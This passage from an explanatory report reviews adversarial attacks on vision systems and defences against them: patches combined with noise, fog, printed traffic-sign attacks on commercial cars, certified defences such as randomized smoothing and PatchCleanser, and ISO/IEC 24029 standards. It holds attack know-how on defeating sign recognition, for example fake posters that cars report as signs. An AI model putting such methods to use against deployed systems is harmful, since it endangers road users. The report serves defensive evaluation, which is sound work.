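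Developers can train on the conditions they expect, but this protection is narrow too. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), models trained on blurred images improved on blur but not on noise, and models trained on noise did the opposite. The severity of the training conditions also matters. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) found that, for traffic signs in snow and rain, training on mild weather worked better for mild conditions and training on severe weather worked better for extreme ones.

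Even a vision system trained on the conditions it will face may fail in them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested a drone detector that had been trained on fog. Its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.515 in clear air and 0.093 in heavy fog. Training on fog improved detection at every fog level and lowered the clear-air score by about 9%, but the detector still missed most drones in heavy fog, even without an attacker.

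### A patch combined with sensor noise

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal studied images that contain both a patch and ordinary noise. They pasted ten patches, which other researchers had optimised against three older classifiers, onto 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. They then added one of three kinds of noise at a fixed, fairly mild severity. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount, shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, and impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values.

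The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the ten classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean | Patch | Patch + Gaussian | Patch + shot | Patch + impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.08 | 29.78 | 3.40 | 2.86 | 1.64 |
| VGG-16 | 78.30 | 46.45 | 6.89 | 5.40 | 2.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.70 | 60.85 | 19.65 | 16.68 | 12.49 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.10 | 82.68 | 68.23 | 64.88 | 62.84 |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.74 | 83.71 | 66.99 | 64.16 | 66.09 |

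The patches were designed to fool ResNet-18, among other classifiers, so its drop to 29.78% is unsurprising. They were not designed to fool ResNet-50, which held up fairly well until noise was added. The two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, lost only about two points to the patch alone but between 17 and 22 points to the patch and noise together, so a test with patches alone would have made them look almost immune.

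The table has no column for noise alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss is due to the combination. Noise by itself might account for most of it. However, the attack success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 7.04% with the patch alone to 27.72% when Gaussian noise was added. These rates are far below the classifiers' error rates, so they probably count only images that received the specific wrong label the patch was designed to produce. Random noise would rarely produce that label by itself, so the increase suggests that noise made the patch more effective.

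The same problem affects the results for object detectors. Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 36.88 on clean images to 33.62 with a patch and 20.89 with a patch and noise. YOLOv8's fell from 36.69 to 33.41, then 15.87. The patches were made for classifiers and did little damage alone, so noise by itself may have caused much of the further loss.

Kumar and Agarwal also built systems to detect whether an image contains a patch. Each system used a pretrained network to turn the image into a list of features, and a simpler classifier to make the decision. They trained the classifier on clean images and images with one of the ten patches, then tested it on new images with either the same patch or one of the other nine.

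The best system was at least 99% accurate when tested with the same patch it had trained on. On patches not used in training, the best combination, ViT features with a simple linear classifier, averaged 79.9% on one image collection and 76.9% on the other. Adding noise to the test images lowered these averages to about 74% and 71%. On the first collection, average accuracy without noise ranged from 73% to 86% depending on the training patch. Adding random noise during training didn't help.

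The patches behind these figures were designed to fool the classifiers, not to avoid the patch detector. The experiment also used digitally pasted patches and only one severity of noise. The classifiers were standard ones, so the results don't directly show how much protection from adversarial training would remain under the same combination.

### Can a digital test stand in for a physical one?

Li and colleagues tested PBCAT almost entirely on digital images and called this "sufficient". They argue that physical attacks usually succeed more often in digital tests than in the real world, because printing errors and changes in lighting weaken the pattern. By this reasoning, a defence that does well in digital tests should do even better outdoors.

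*The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks generally need much larger changes than digital ones to survive the camera, varying light and distortions in shape. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, found that patches optimised on images about 600 pixels wide work poorly on driving images of 1,200 pixels or more, where pedestrians take up a smaller part of the picture.

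Digital scores can also exaggerate the harm an attack does. If a detector draws a box around only a pedestrian's upper body, the overlap with the correct box may be less than half, and average precision counts the person as missed, even though a car would probably still brake. Cao and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if no predicted box touches the person.

The argument fails, however, if the conditions that weaken the attack weaken the detector more. Every classifier in the patch-and-noise study did worse when noise was added, even though noise covers the patch too and should damage the attacker's pattern. The drone detector's failure in fog shows that weather can ruin detection without any attack. A defence that scores 60 on clear digital images could easily score less at night.

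The first part doesn't always hold either. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made posters that people mostly don't see as traffic signs but that detectors report as STOP signs. They tested the posters in a digital simulation and then outdoors as 60-centimetre prints. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

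| Detector | Digital simulation | Printed, in sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 92.8 | 94 |
| YOLOv4 | 78.6 | 64 |
| YOLOv5 | 82.2 | 92 |
| YOLOv11 | 84.4 | 81 |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.9 | 100 |
| Mask R-CNN | 100 | 98 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 99 |

The two results are close for most detectors, but the digital test underestimated the danger to DETR by more than half. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulation rotated and resized the posters at random, whereas the outdoor test showed them straight on. Still, a purely digital test can't reveal this kind of mismatch.

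Li and colleagues made one physical check, using four videos of people in adversarial clothing indoors and outdoors. The PBCAT detector found the wearers in most frames, while the undefended one often missed them. Li and colleagues give no scores for these videos. The makers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT supplied the footage, which came from work that predates PBCAT. The results are encouraging, but they don't show how the detector would do against clothing designed to beat it.

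### Tests on commercial cars

Researchers have been fooling commercial traffic-sign systems with printed signs since at least *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), but the early tests usually involved a single car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 or 2024 car models from major brands. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide STOP or speed limit signs from recognition systems, designed each against two publicly available detectors, and drove each car past the signs three times.

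Two of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign worked every time and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original research had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors that the attacks weren't designed for. The reported rates also didn't predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, hid the STOP sign from one car in all three runs.

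Part of the explanation may be that many cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, and waited. Three of the four cars still remembered it after 60 seconds. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, whereas a fake sign only has to fool the car once. If the approach contains m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack's success rate in stretch j is f_j, then

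$$P(\text{hide})=\prod_{j=1}^{m}f_j,\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

If the success rate is 50% in each of five stretches, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and a fake sign about 97%. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but an attack that works in one stretch is probably more likely to work in the next. This would make hiding somewhat easier and faking somewhat harder than calculated.

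Averages over distance can therefore be very misleading. The next table shows how often three printed hiding attacks fooled the detectors they were designed against. The last row gives their estimated success rate against a car with memory. All figures are percentages.

| Distance | RP₂ | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
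| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| Average | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Whole approach | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

Memory can't explain why all the failed attacks failed, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted every attack, and the car they fooled did remember signs. The tests took place in bright afternoon sun at 5 miles per hour, so they don't rule out successful attacks at night or in rain.

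Fake signs have worked far better on real cars, as the formula would predict. Ma and colleagues drove two commercial cars past their posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each set-up, and the cars displayed a speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. A single false detection as the car passes is enough for the attack to succeed, which would also make a defence harder to certify.

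### What a test has to vary

A test that changes only the attack will miss much of this. For each attack, the assessor also needs to vary the conditions in which the camera sees it:

- Distance, with a separate result for each range. The fake STOP sign always fooled YOLOv4 within 10 metres, but only 17% of the time at 25 to 30 metres. A fake speed limit sign was less effective against Faster R-CNN within 5 metres (53%) than at 5 to 15 metres (100%), so testing only at close range isn't safe either.
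- Angle, including turned bodies and creased clothing as well as signs seen from the side.
- Lighting. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the fake STOP sign worked 85.4% of the time in sun and 47.8% at night, while the fake speed limit sign stayed above 96% in both.
- Print, including size, material and colour errors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, photographed printed patches indoors and outdoors, but they show example pictures rather than success rates, so a reader can't tell how much the printing mattered.
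- Camera, including resolution and sensor noise, since both can change how well a patch works.

To find out whether noise makes a patch more dangerous, an assessor has to test the clean scene, the noise alone, the patch alone and both together. The same four tests would work with fog or darkness in place of noise.

The number of tests grows quickly. Three angles, three light levels, two prints and two cameras make 36 combinations, before any repeats. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for three runs past each of 14 signs, and estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed. But with only three runs, an attack that works 63% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing in all of them, if the runs are independent. A sensible compromise is to search for the worst combinations in simulation, then test those many times with printed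 attacks and the actual camera, along with a random sample of the others in case the simulation is wrong.

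## What do mathematical proofs of robustness cover?

A robustness proof covers every attack within its threat model and none outside it. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it holds however an attacker produces the altered image. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies such a proof to software that matches copies of known images, describes its guarantee this way.

A proof of robustness covers an unforeseen method of attack only if the changes the attack makes to the image are of the kind and size covered by the proof. For example, a proof from 2017 against every pixel change with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5 would have covered any spatial warp that changed the pixels by less than that, although nobody had published the attack yet. But most warps that would be useful to an attacker make a much larger ℓ2 change, so the proof would not have covered them.

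### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives almost any classifier some provable resistance to ℓ2 noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the usual version in 2019. It works like this:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and count the labels.
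3. Output the most common label.
4. From the counts, work out pA, a cautiously low estimate of how often noisy copies get that label, and pB, a cautiously high estimate for the runner-up.
5. Calculate the radius R, the ℓ2 length below which no change to the image can alter the output.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the radius as

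$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof relies on the fact that changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the label counts can't change much. In the worst case, the probability of the top label falls to

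$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big)$$

and the runner-up's probability rises by the same rule with a plus sign. In the example, a change of length 0.32 can reduce the top label from 90% to 74% at worst and raise the runner-up from 10% to 26%. At 0.64 both reach 50%, and the proof goes no further.

The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original classifier. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because pA and pB are estimated from a random sample. *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that the user chooses this failure probability. A lower probability requires more copies or gives a smaller radius. Smoothing is slow because the model has to run on every copy. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives 2,000 runs per image as an example.

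### How small a radius of 0.64 is

The table compares the radius in the example with some changes to a 224 × 224 pixel colour image whose pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Change | Calculation | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value of one pixel, changed by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest change that the proof covers | | 0.64 |
| All 150,528 values, changed by 8/255 | √150,528 × 8/255 | 12.2 |
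| All values in a 32×32 patch, changed by 0.5 | √3,072 × 0.5 | 27.7 |

The proof covers an attack that changes one colour value by half its range, but not one that changes two values by that much. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the image, the proof covers a shift of about 0.0016 in each value, which is less than half of one brightness level out of 255. The standard noise budget is 19 times too large for this proof, and the patch is 43 times too large. The proof therefore can't rule out either attack, though either could still fail.

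More noise gives a larger radius, but covering a length of 12.2 would take so much noise that very little of the picture would be left. Even if all 2,000 copies get the same label, pA can't exceed about 0.9965 at a failure probability of 0.1%, so R is at most 2.7σ. A radius of 12.2 therefore needs a σ of about 4.5, more than four times the distance from black to white.

The same radius covers stronger noise on a smaller image. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 3,072 values, noise that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. A certified radius is therefore hard to interpret without the image size.

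Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for converting between norms. For an image with d values, an ℓ2 proof with radius R also covers ℓ1 changes up to R, but ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d. An attacker can exploit this by using a different norm from the developer.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation replaces every input value with the range the attacker could choose from, then calculates the range of every number inside the network, layer by layer, without sampling. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed attack can change the answer. ISO has a standard on formal methods of this kind.

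The result has no failure probability, but it is often pessimistic. The calculation treats the worst cases of different units as if they could all happen at once, so the ranges widen from layer to layer. As a result, the method may fail to prove that a robust image is robust. Developers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares four such training methods and finds that the best choice depends on the dataset and on how much accuracy on clean images the developer will give up. Cullen and colleagues consider proofs of this kind infeasible for complex networks or high-dimensional data because they need too much time and memory.

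Another approach limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in any input. It can be ten times faster than smoothing, but it works with fewer network designs and often certifies smaller radii.

### Double masking against patches

Researchers have also applied bound propagation to patches, but it took too much computation to use on ImageNet. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses a much simpler method, covering up parts of the image. Once a mask hides the whole patch, the patch can't affect the model's output.

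The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the set of masks must include at least one that hides it completely wherever it may be. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, Xiang and colleagues set the spacing s and the mask width m to

$$s=\Big\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\Big\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch (2% of the area) and six positions along each side, the masks are 64 pixels wide and 33 pixels apart. That makes 36 masks. The defence then works as follows:

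1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, output that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every mask in the set on top of it, one at a time. If the label stays the same throughout, output it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, output the majority label.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The order of the masks doesn't matter, and a mask paired with itself is the same as a single mask, so with 36 masks the tester must check 666 predictions, 630 for pairs of different masks and 36 for single masks.

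Suppose an image meets this condition, and an attacker adds a patch. At least one mask hides the patch. Call it M. Under M, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under M, so the classifier gives the right label. The defence could only output a wrong label in one of three ways, and each is impossible:

- All 36 masks agree on a wrong label. They can't, because M gives the right one.
- A minority mask gives a wrong label and keeps it through the second round. It can't, because the second round adds M, which hides the patch and restores the right label.
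- The majority label is wrong and wins by default. It can't, because M would then be a minority mask. The patch stays hidden under M throughout the second round, so every prediction is right, and the defence outputs that label before it reaches the default.

This argument does not depend on what the patch looks like, so it covers natural-looking patches, which some of the patch finders in earlier experiments missed, and patches from future attack methods.

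The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the share of test images for which the proof works and the predicted label is correct. Each row uses masks suited to its patch size.

| Square patch | Share of image | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 22×22 | 1% | 66.4 |
| 32×32 | 2% | 62.1 |
| 39×39 | 3% | 59.0 |
| 64×64 | 8% | 46.1 |
| 112×112 | 25% | 20.5 |

The best earlier defence had reached 26.0% for the 2% patch. Double masking lowers the network's clean accuracy only slightly, from 84.8% to 83.9%, but it is slow, taking 672 milliseconds per image. Xiang and colleagues reduced this to 79 milliseconds by using fewer, larger masks, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

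### When the patch proof lapses

The proof holds only for patches up to a certain size. With the 36 masks above, a patch one pixel too wide can be left partly uncovered by every mask. For example, the first mask ends at pixel 63 from the left edge and the second starts at pixel 33, so neither fully covers a patch that spans pixels 32 to 64. The attacker can then influence all 36 masked images. The defence may still give the right answer, but the proof no longer applies.

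A second patch causes the same problem, since no single mask covers two opposite corners. For two patches, Xiang and colleagues use pairs of masks, and the classifier then has to be right under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that would take 66,711 predictions per image instead of 666. On 500 test images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against one patch of 2%. Certified accuracy also varied with the patch's shape, from 68.2% for a 1% square to 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area.

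Developers can allow for a larger patch than they expect, which barely affects clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy gradually. But a sticker fills more of the image as it gets closer to the camera. One that fills 2% of the image at ten metres fills about 8% at five, so a developer who sets up the masks for ten metres has no guarantee at five. A patterned shirt seen from nearby can easily exceed any size in the table.

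PatchCleanser also works only for classifiers that give one label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that list several objects. A surveillance detector outputs boxes as well as labels, so neither proof applies to it directly.

### Guaranteed recovery and guaranteed detection

PatchCleanser guarantees recovery, meaning the system still gives the right label when someone adds a patch. Other systems guarantee only detection, meaning they raise a warning whenever a patch changes the label.

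Detection is easier to prove because it needs only one round of masking. The system warns if any masked version of the image gets a different label from the image itself. Suppose the clean image gets the right label under every mask. If a patch makes the system output a wrong label, the masked version that hides the patch still gets the right one, and the disagreement triggers a warning. However, an attacker can trigger warnings on purpose. This only adds work for guards at a staffed checkpoint, but a driverless car can't rely on a person to read a road sign after a warning.

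*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) combines the two guarantees by running two recovery systems side by side. One is a version of PatchCleanser. The other classifies many small pieces of the image and takes a vote. If a patch can touch at most two pieces, it can switch two votes from the leading label to a rival, so a lead of five votes to none shrinks to three to two at worst. CrossCert warns if the two systems disagree or if PatchCleanser falls back on its majority label.

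CrossCert offers a stronger guarantee than certified recovery, which Zhou and colleagues call "unwavering": no patch within the size limit can change the label or trigger a warning. With a 1% patch on ImageNet, it certified detection for 67.84% of images, recovery for 61.86% and the unwavering guarantee for 44.68%. For images with certified recovery but not the unwavering guarantee, an attacker may be able to trigger a warning, which would stop any system set to halt when warned.

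HiCert, a later system from the same group, guarantees detection for more images. Earlier detection proofs fail if any masked version of the clean image gets a wrong label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, showed that detection can still be guaranteed for such images if the classifier has low confidence in every wrong label. HiCert therefore also warns when any masked version gets a label with confidence below a threshold τ. An attack escapes detection only if every masked version gets the same wrong label with high confidence. But the version whose mask hides the patch is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so its label is either right or has low confidence, and both cases trigger a warning.

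The next table compares the systems on ImageNet with a 2% patch. They use different networks, so small differences don't mean much.

| System | Guarantee | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | Recovery | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| CrossCert | Recovery | 81.8 | 57.8 |
| CrossCert | Detection | 81.8 | 63.2 |
| CrossCert | Right label without a warning | 81.8 | 39.5 |
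| Agreement under single masks | Detection | 82.5 | 69.3 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | Detection | 82.5 | 82.0 |

HiCert's certified accuracy is only half a point below its clean accuracy, but it raises false alerts on 48.6% of the clean images it labels correctly, compared with 16.0% for the simpler rule. At τ = 0.9, certified accuracy is 82.4% and the false alert rate is 83.4%. Certified detection figures mean little without the false alert rate, because a system that warned about every image would have a perfect detection guarantee and be useless.

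The extra warnings do add some protection. In one test with a real attack and a larger patch, HiCert caught every harmful version of 94% of the images, compared with 67.2% for the simpler rule. This trade-off may be a good one at a checkpoint where someone can look at the flagged images, but probably not on a motorway.

### Rotation, blur and combinations of changes

Proofs for rotation or blur need a threat model with a few parameters, such as an angle, instead of a limit on how much each pixel can change. As the angle changes, each pixel value follows a curve. The verifier encloses this curve between straight lines, then uses bound propagation to check that the model's prediction stays the same for every angle in the range.

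The provable ranges are still small. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) studies how the image of a flat scene changes as the camera moves. One experiment used a classifier that tells pilots whether the runway is visible. The proof succeeded for 16% of test images when the camera could shift by 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it could rotate by one degree. The developers hadn't trained this classifier to be robust, so doing that might help a lot. On handwritten digits, which are much simpler, the share fell from 76% at one degree of sideways rotation to 25% at five degrees and zero at ten. The proof method may cause some of that fall, because its straight-line approximations fit the curves less well over larger ranges.

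Blur is easier to describe mathematically. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If B is the fully blurred version of image x, then

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,B,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

covers every strength in between. Each pixel now depends on the single number t and follows an exactly straight line, so the bounds can be much tighter than for independent noise on every pixel. The proof covers only this type of blur, however. A shake in another direction needs a different B. *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations*, from July 2026, is about training networks so that proofs of this kind succeed, with the motion blur from a shaking camera as its main example.

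A narrow threat model makes a network look safer. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), a verifier proved 156 to 185 test cases safe under a restricted model of motion blur, depending on the blur's angle. Under a broader set of "dual" perturbations, it proved only 53 to 126 safe. Someone who saw only the first result could not tell how much it depended on the restriction.

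Developers can sometimes base the threat model on the actual camera. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes verifying an industrial wildfire detector using a blur formula from the sensor's manufacturer. The formula was too complicated for the verifier, so the developers trained a small neural network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The small network's four inputs are the target's horizontal and vertical offset, its brightness and the spread of the blur. The proof applies to this imitation rather than the formula itself, but the developers found the imitation's error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. This threat model is more convincing than an arbitrary pixel budget, though it covers optical effects rather than an attacker.

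A developer can cover several families of attack by proving robustness to each one separately. If no ℓ2 noise of length 0.5 changes the answer and no one-degree rotation does either, an attacker who has to choose between them will fail. The two proofs don't cover an attacker who uses both on the same image, as in the mixed attacks by Tramèr and Boneh. To cover that attacker, the threat model has to include the combined changes, which makes the proof harder. Cullen and colleagues note that earlier attempts to combine certificates still used only ℓ2 changes, and they call for methods that cover more of what an attacker can do.

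### Statistical guarantees against a named attack

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, offer a different kind of certificate, which applies to a model's average performance instead of to individual images. The tester chooses one attack, such as the multi-step search used in adversarial training, and fixes its norm and budget. The attack still has some settings λ that the attacker can adjust, such as the number of steps. The risk is the share of images that the model labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, under the most harmful settings on the tester's list Λ:

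$$R^{*}=\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \Pr\big[f(X)=Y\ \text{ and }\ f(A_{\lambda}(X))\ne Y\big]$$

(This R* is a risk and has nothing to do with the radius R.) The tester then sets two limits. The first, α, is the highest acceptable risk. The second, ζ, limits the probability of declaring a model safe when its risk is actually above α:

$$\Pr\big[\text{declare safe}\ \big|\ R^{*}>\alpha\big]\le\zeta$$

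To check a model, the tester collects images that were not part of its training data, attacks them under different settings, and calculates how likely so few successful attacks would be if the true risk were above α. The model passes if this probability is at most ζ even for the worst settings. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images with α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. By their formula, the attack could succeed on at most about 80 images, rather than 100, because the test allows for a lucky sample.

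The chance that a model that passes at ζ = 0.05 is safe depends on how many unsafe models people submit as well as on ζ, so it isn't necessarily 95%. The limit α leaves out images that the model gets wrong without any attack, so the total error rate can be higher than α. A model that gets 20% of images wrong without any attack and has a risk of 10% could get 30% of attacked images wrong.

The main limitation of PROSAC is that its certificate covers only the changes that the named attack's search method finds, whereas a smoothing proof covers every possible change within its radius. The longer patch searches by Rao and colleagues showed that this difference can be large. If Λ stops at 100 steps, a model could pass and still fail badly against an attacker who takes 1,000. Feng and colleagues point out that the method controls only false declarations of safety, so it may reject models that are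 safe.

Zargarbashi and colleagues use related statistics to reduce the computation needed for certification. They tune a fast substitute for smoothing on a set of unlabelled images, so that each new image needs only one run of the model. The substitute keeps much of smoothing's certified performance at small radii. But the guarantee now only limits how often, on average over future images, the substitute approves an image whose label an attacker could flip, so any particular approval could be wrong.

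These averages hold only if future images resemble those used for calibration. A camera calibrated on clear days has no such guarantee in fog.

### Do proofs make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even harm it. Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label and can't show whether someone has already attacked the image. Suppose an attacker alters a STOP sign so much that 90% of its noisy copies come out as "speed limit". Smoothing with σ = 0.5 then certifies the wrong answer with a radius of 0.64, just as it would a right one. Even a classifier that gives every image the same label with a probability of 0.75 gets a certificate for every image.

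They also argue that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees a radius of 0.64 knows that smaller changes won't work and can start by trying larger ones. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

More broadly, they worry that buyers will take "guaranteed" to mean protected against everything and neglect other defences, which would make certificates "security theater". They support this prediction about people's behaviour mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies can use as advertising. The prediction is plausible, because a proof is so different from what most people understand by a certificate.

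Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but think the false sense of security it creates will probably outweigh the benefit. They also argue that non-technical users need to understand the certificates' limits, because those users will eventually rely on the certificates too.

A stronger reply is that Xiang and colleagues check their proof on test images with known labels and count an image only if the model's answer is right, so a classifier that always gives the same label would score very badly. The result is a lower limit on the model's accuracy on those images under any attack in the threat model. They explicitly don't aim to guarantee the model's answers on individual images once it is in use. This answers the objection about certified wrong answers, provided that the certificate describes the model's measured accuracy and isn't attached to each new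 image.

Unlike attack tests, proofs also guarantee robustness against future attacks of the kind they cover. A better attack can always overturn a test result, as happened with diffusion purifiers. If the 62.1% for PatchCleanser is correct, no future patch within the size limit can lower it on the same images. That seems to me a good reason to use proofs where they exist, as long as the developer also tests against everything the proofs don't cover.

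Even then, results on standard image collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not transfer to other images, Cullen and colleagues warn, so a buyer would need certified accuracy measured on footage from the cameras they plan to use. The software must also implement the mathematics correctly. Researchers have broken privacy guarantees by exploiting the way computers round numbers, and Cullen and colleagues want certification code checked for similar flaws before anyone relies on it.

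## How do safety and robustness standards define and measure robustness?

International standards define robustness broadly, but the tests they describe cover only the conditions that the developer has listed. The developer largely decides whether that list includes deliberate attacks. One of the main safety standards for automated driving excludes cybersecurity threats.

No single standard dominates. *State of play and future directions in industrial computer vision AI standards* (Stefanidou, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues, 2025) listed 21 standards and drafts for computer vision, eight of which deal with security, robustness or risk management. It found that no security protocols for such systems are universally adopted, and that evaluation methods vary so much that developers report performance inconsistently.

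### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

The documents closest to the subject are the three parts of ISO/IEC 24029, from a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They cover the robustness of neural networks in general, with images as one type of input.

- Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview. As a technical report, it gives background and sets no requirements.
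- Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full international standard on formal methods, which use mathematical proof.
- Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is a draft on statistical methods, which measure performance on sample data.

The Greek standards body took comments on ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 until 27 March 2026, and ISO/IEC scheduled voting to close on 28 April. The final text may differ from the draft described here.

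### From "any circumstances" to a written list

Under the definition in ISO/IEC's Part 1, an AI system is robust if it keeps performing equally well "under any circumstances". A note adds that these circumstances can include hardware failure as well as changes in the input. The draft of Part 3 repeats the definition. Taken literally, the definition covers every attack that anyone could invent, so no vision system would meet it.

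Part 1 acknowledges that testers are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee anything about performance. It also says that adversarial examples expose built-in malfunctions of deep neural networks, which developers can reduce only to a certain degree.

The procedure in Part 1 is therefore much narrower than the definition. The organisation states its robustness goals and chooses metrics, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system has met the goals. The decision depends on how precisely the organisation states those goals. Part 1's example of a goal that is too vague is that a network should cope with inputs unlike its training data. A network could meet or fail this goal completely, depending on which inputs the tester picks.

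The improved version in Part 1 adds that the inputs come from the same domain and can be physically realisable or hypothetical, and that the tester will use a named set of metrics. This is better but still far too loose for attacks, because it specifies no perturbation budget or attack family. A tester could satisfy it with faint noise or with an adversarial shirt, and the two tests could easily give opposite results.

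If the system fails, the organisation returns to an earlier step to correct the problem. It may add goals, change the metrics or plan new tests. This makes sense when the first test was badly designed, but it also allows a developer to replace a metric the system failed with one that is easier to pass. A buyer would learn more from a report that included the failed rounds.

### What the domain of use leaves open

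The domain of use limits what the developer has to consider. ISO/IEC's Part 2 defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, described by attributes of its environment. One example is a face recognition camera. Faces must be at least 40 by 40 pixels, detection typically needs more than 70% of the face to be visible, and the system works best when the camera is level with the face.

These attributes are useful for describing ordinary conditions, but they don't distinguish ordinary glasses from adversarial ones. Both leave more than 70% of the face visible, so both are inside the domain. A developer can describe the domain carefully, test the system with hundreds of normal glasses, and never find out that a printed adversarial pair defeats it, so the developer has to name the attack separately.

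Part 2 describes robustness specifications as covering conditions that can "naturally or adversarially change", but the worked examples that follow all involve natural changes, such as a patient lying at a slightly different angle in a scanner, or weather and pollution in front of a self-driving car.

Part 2 also distinguishes local robustness, which concerns changes to one sample image, from global robustness, which must hold for every possible input. A local property might require a classifier to still label a particular car photograph "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Global properties suit systems whose inputs have clear meanings, such as aircraft collision avoidance, where an engineer can write down the valid range of each input. This is much harder with pixels, because a single pixel value means nothing by itself. Proofs for vision systems are therefore usually local, like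 those for smoothing and double masking.

The standard requires a proof of stability (an unchanged output) to specify at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property proven. This is close to requiring a stated threat model. The standard also requires that anyone comparing two networks use the same task, domain and objective, which rules out, for example, ranking a network proven stable under one-degree rotations against one proven stable under ℓ2 noise. Neither rule specifies which threat model the developer should choose.

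### How Part 3 measures a loss of performance

Under ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, the assessment starts before the network exists:

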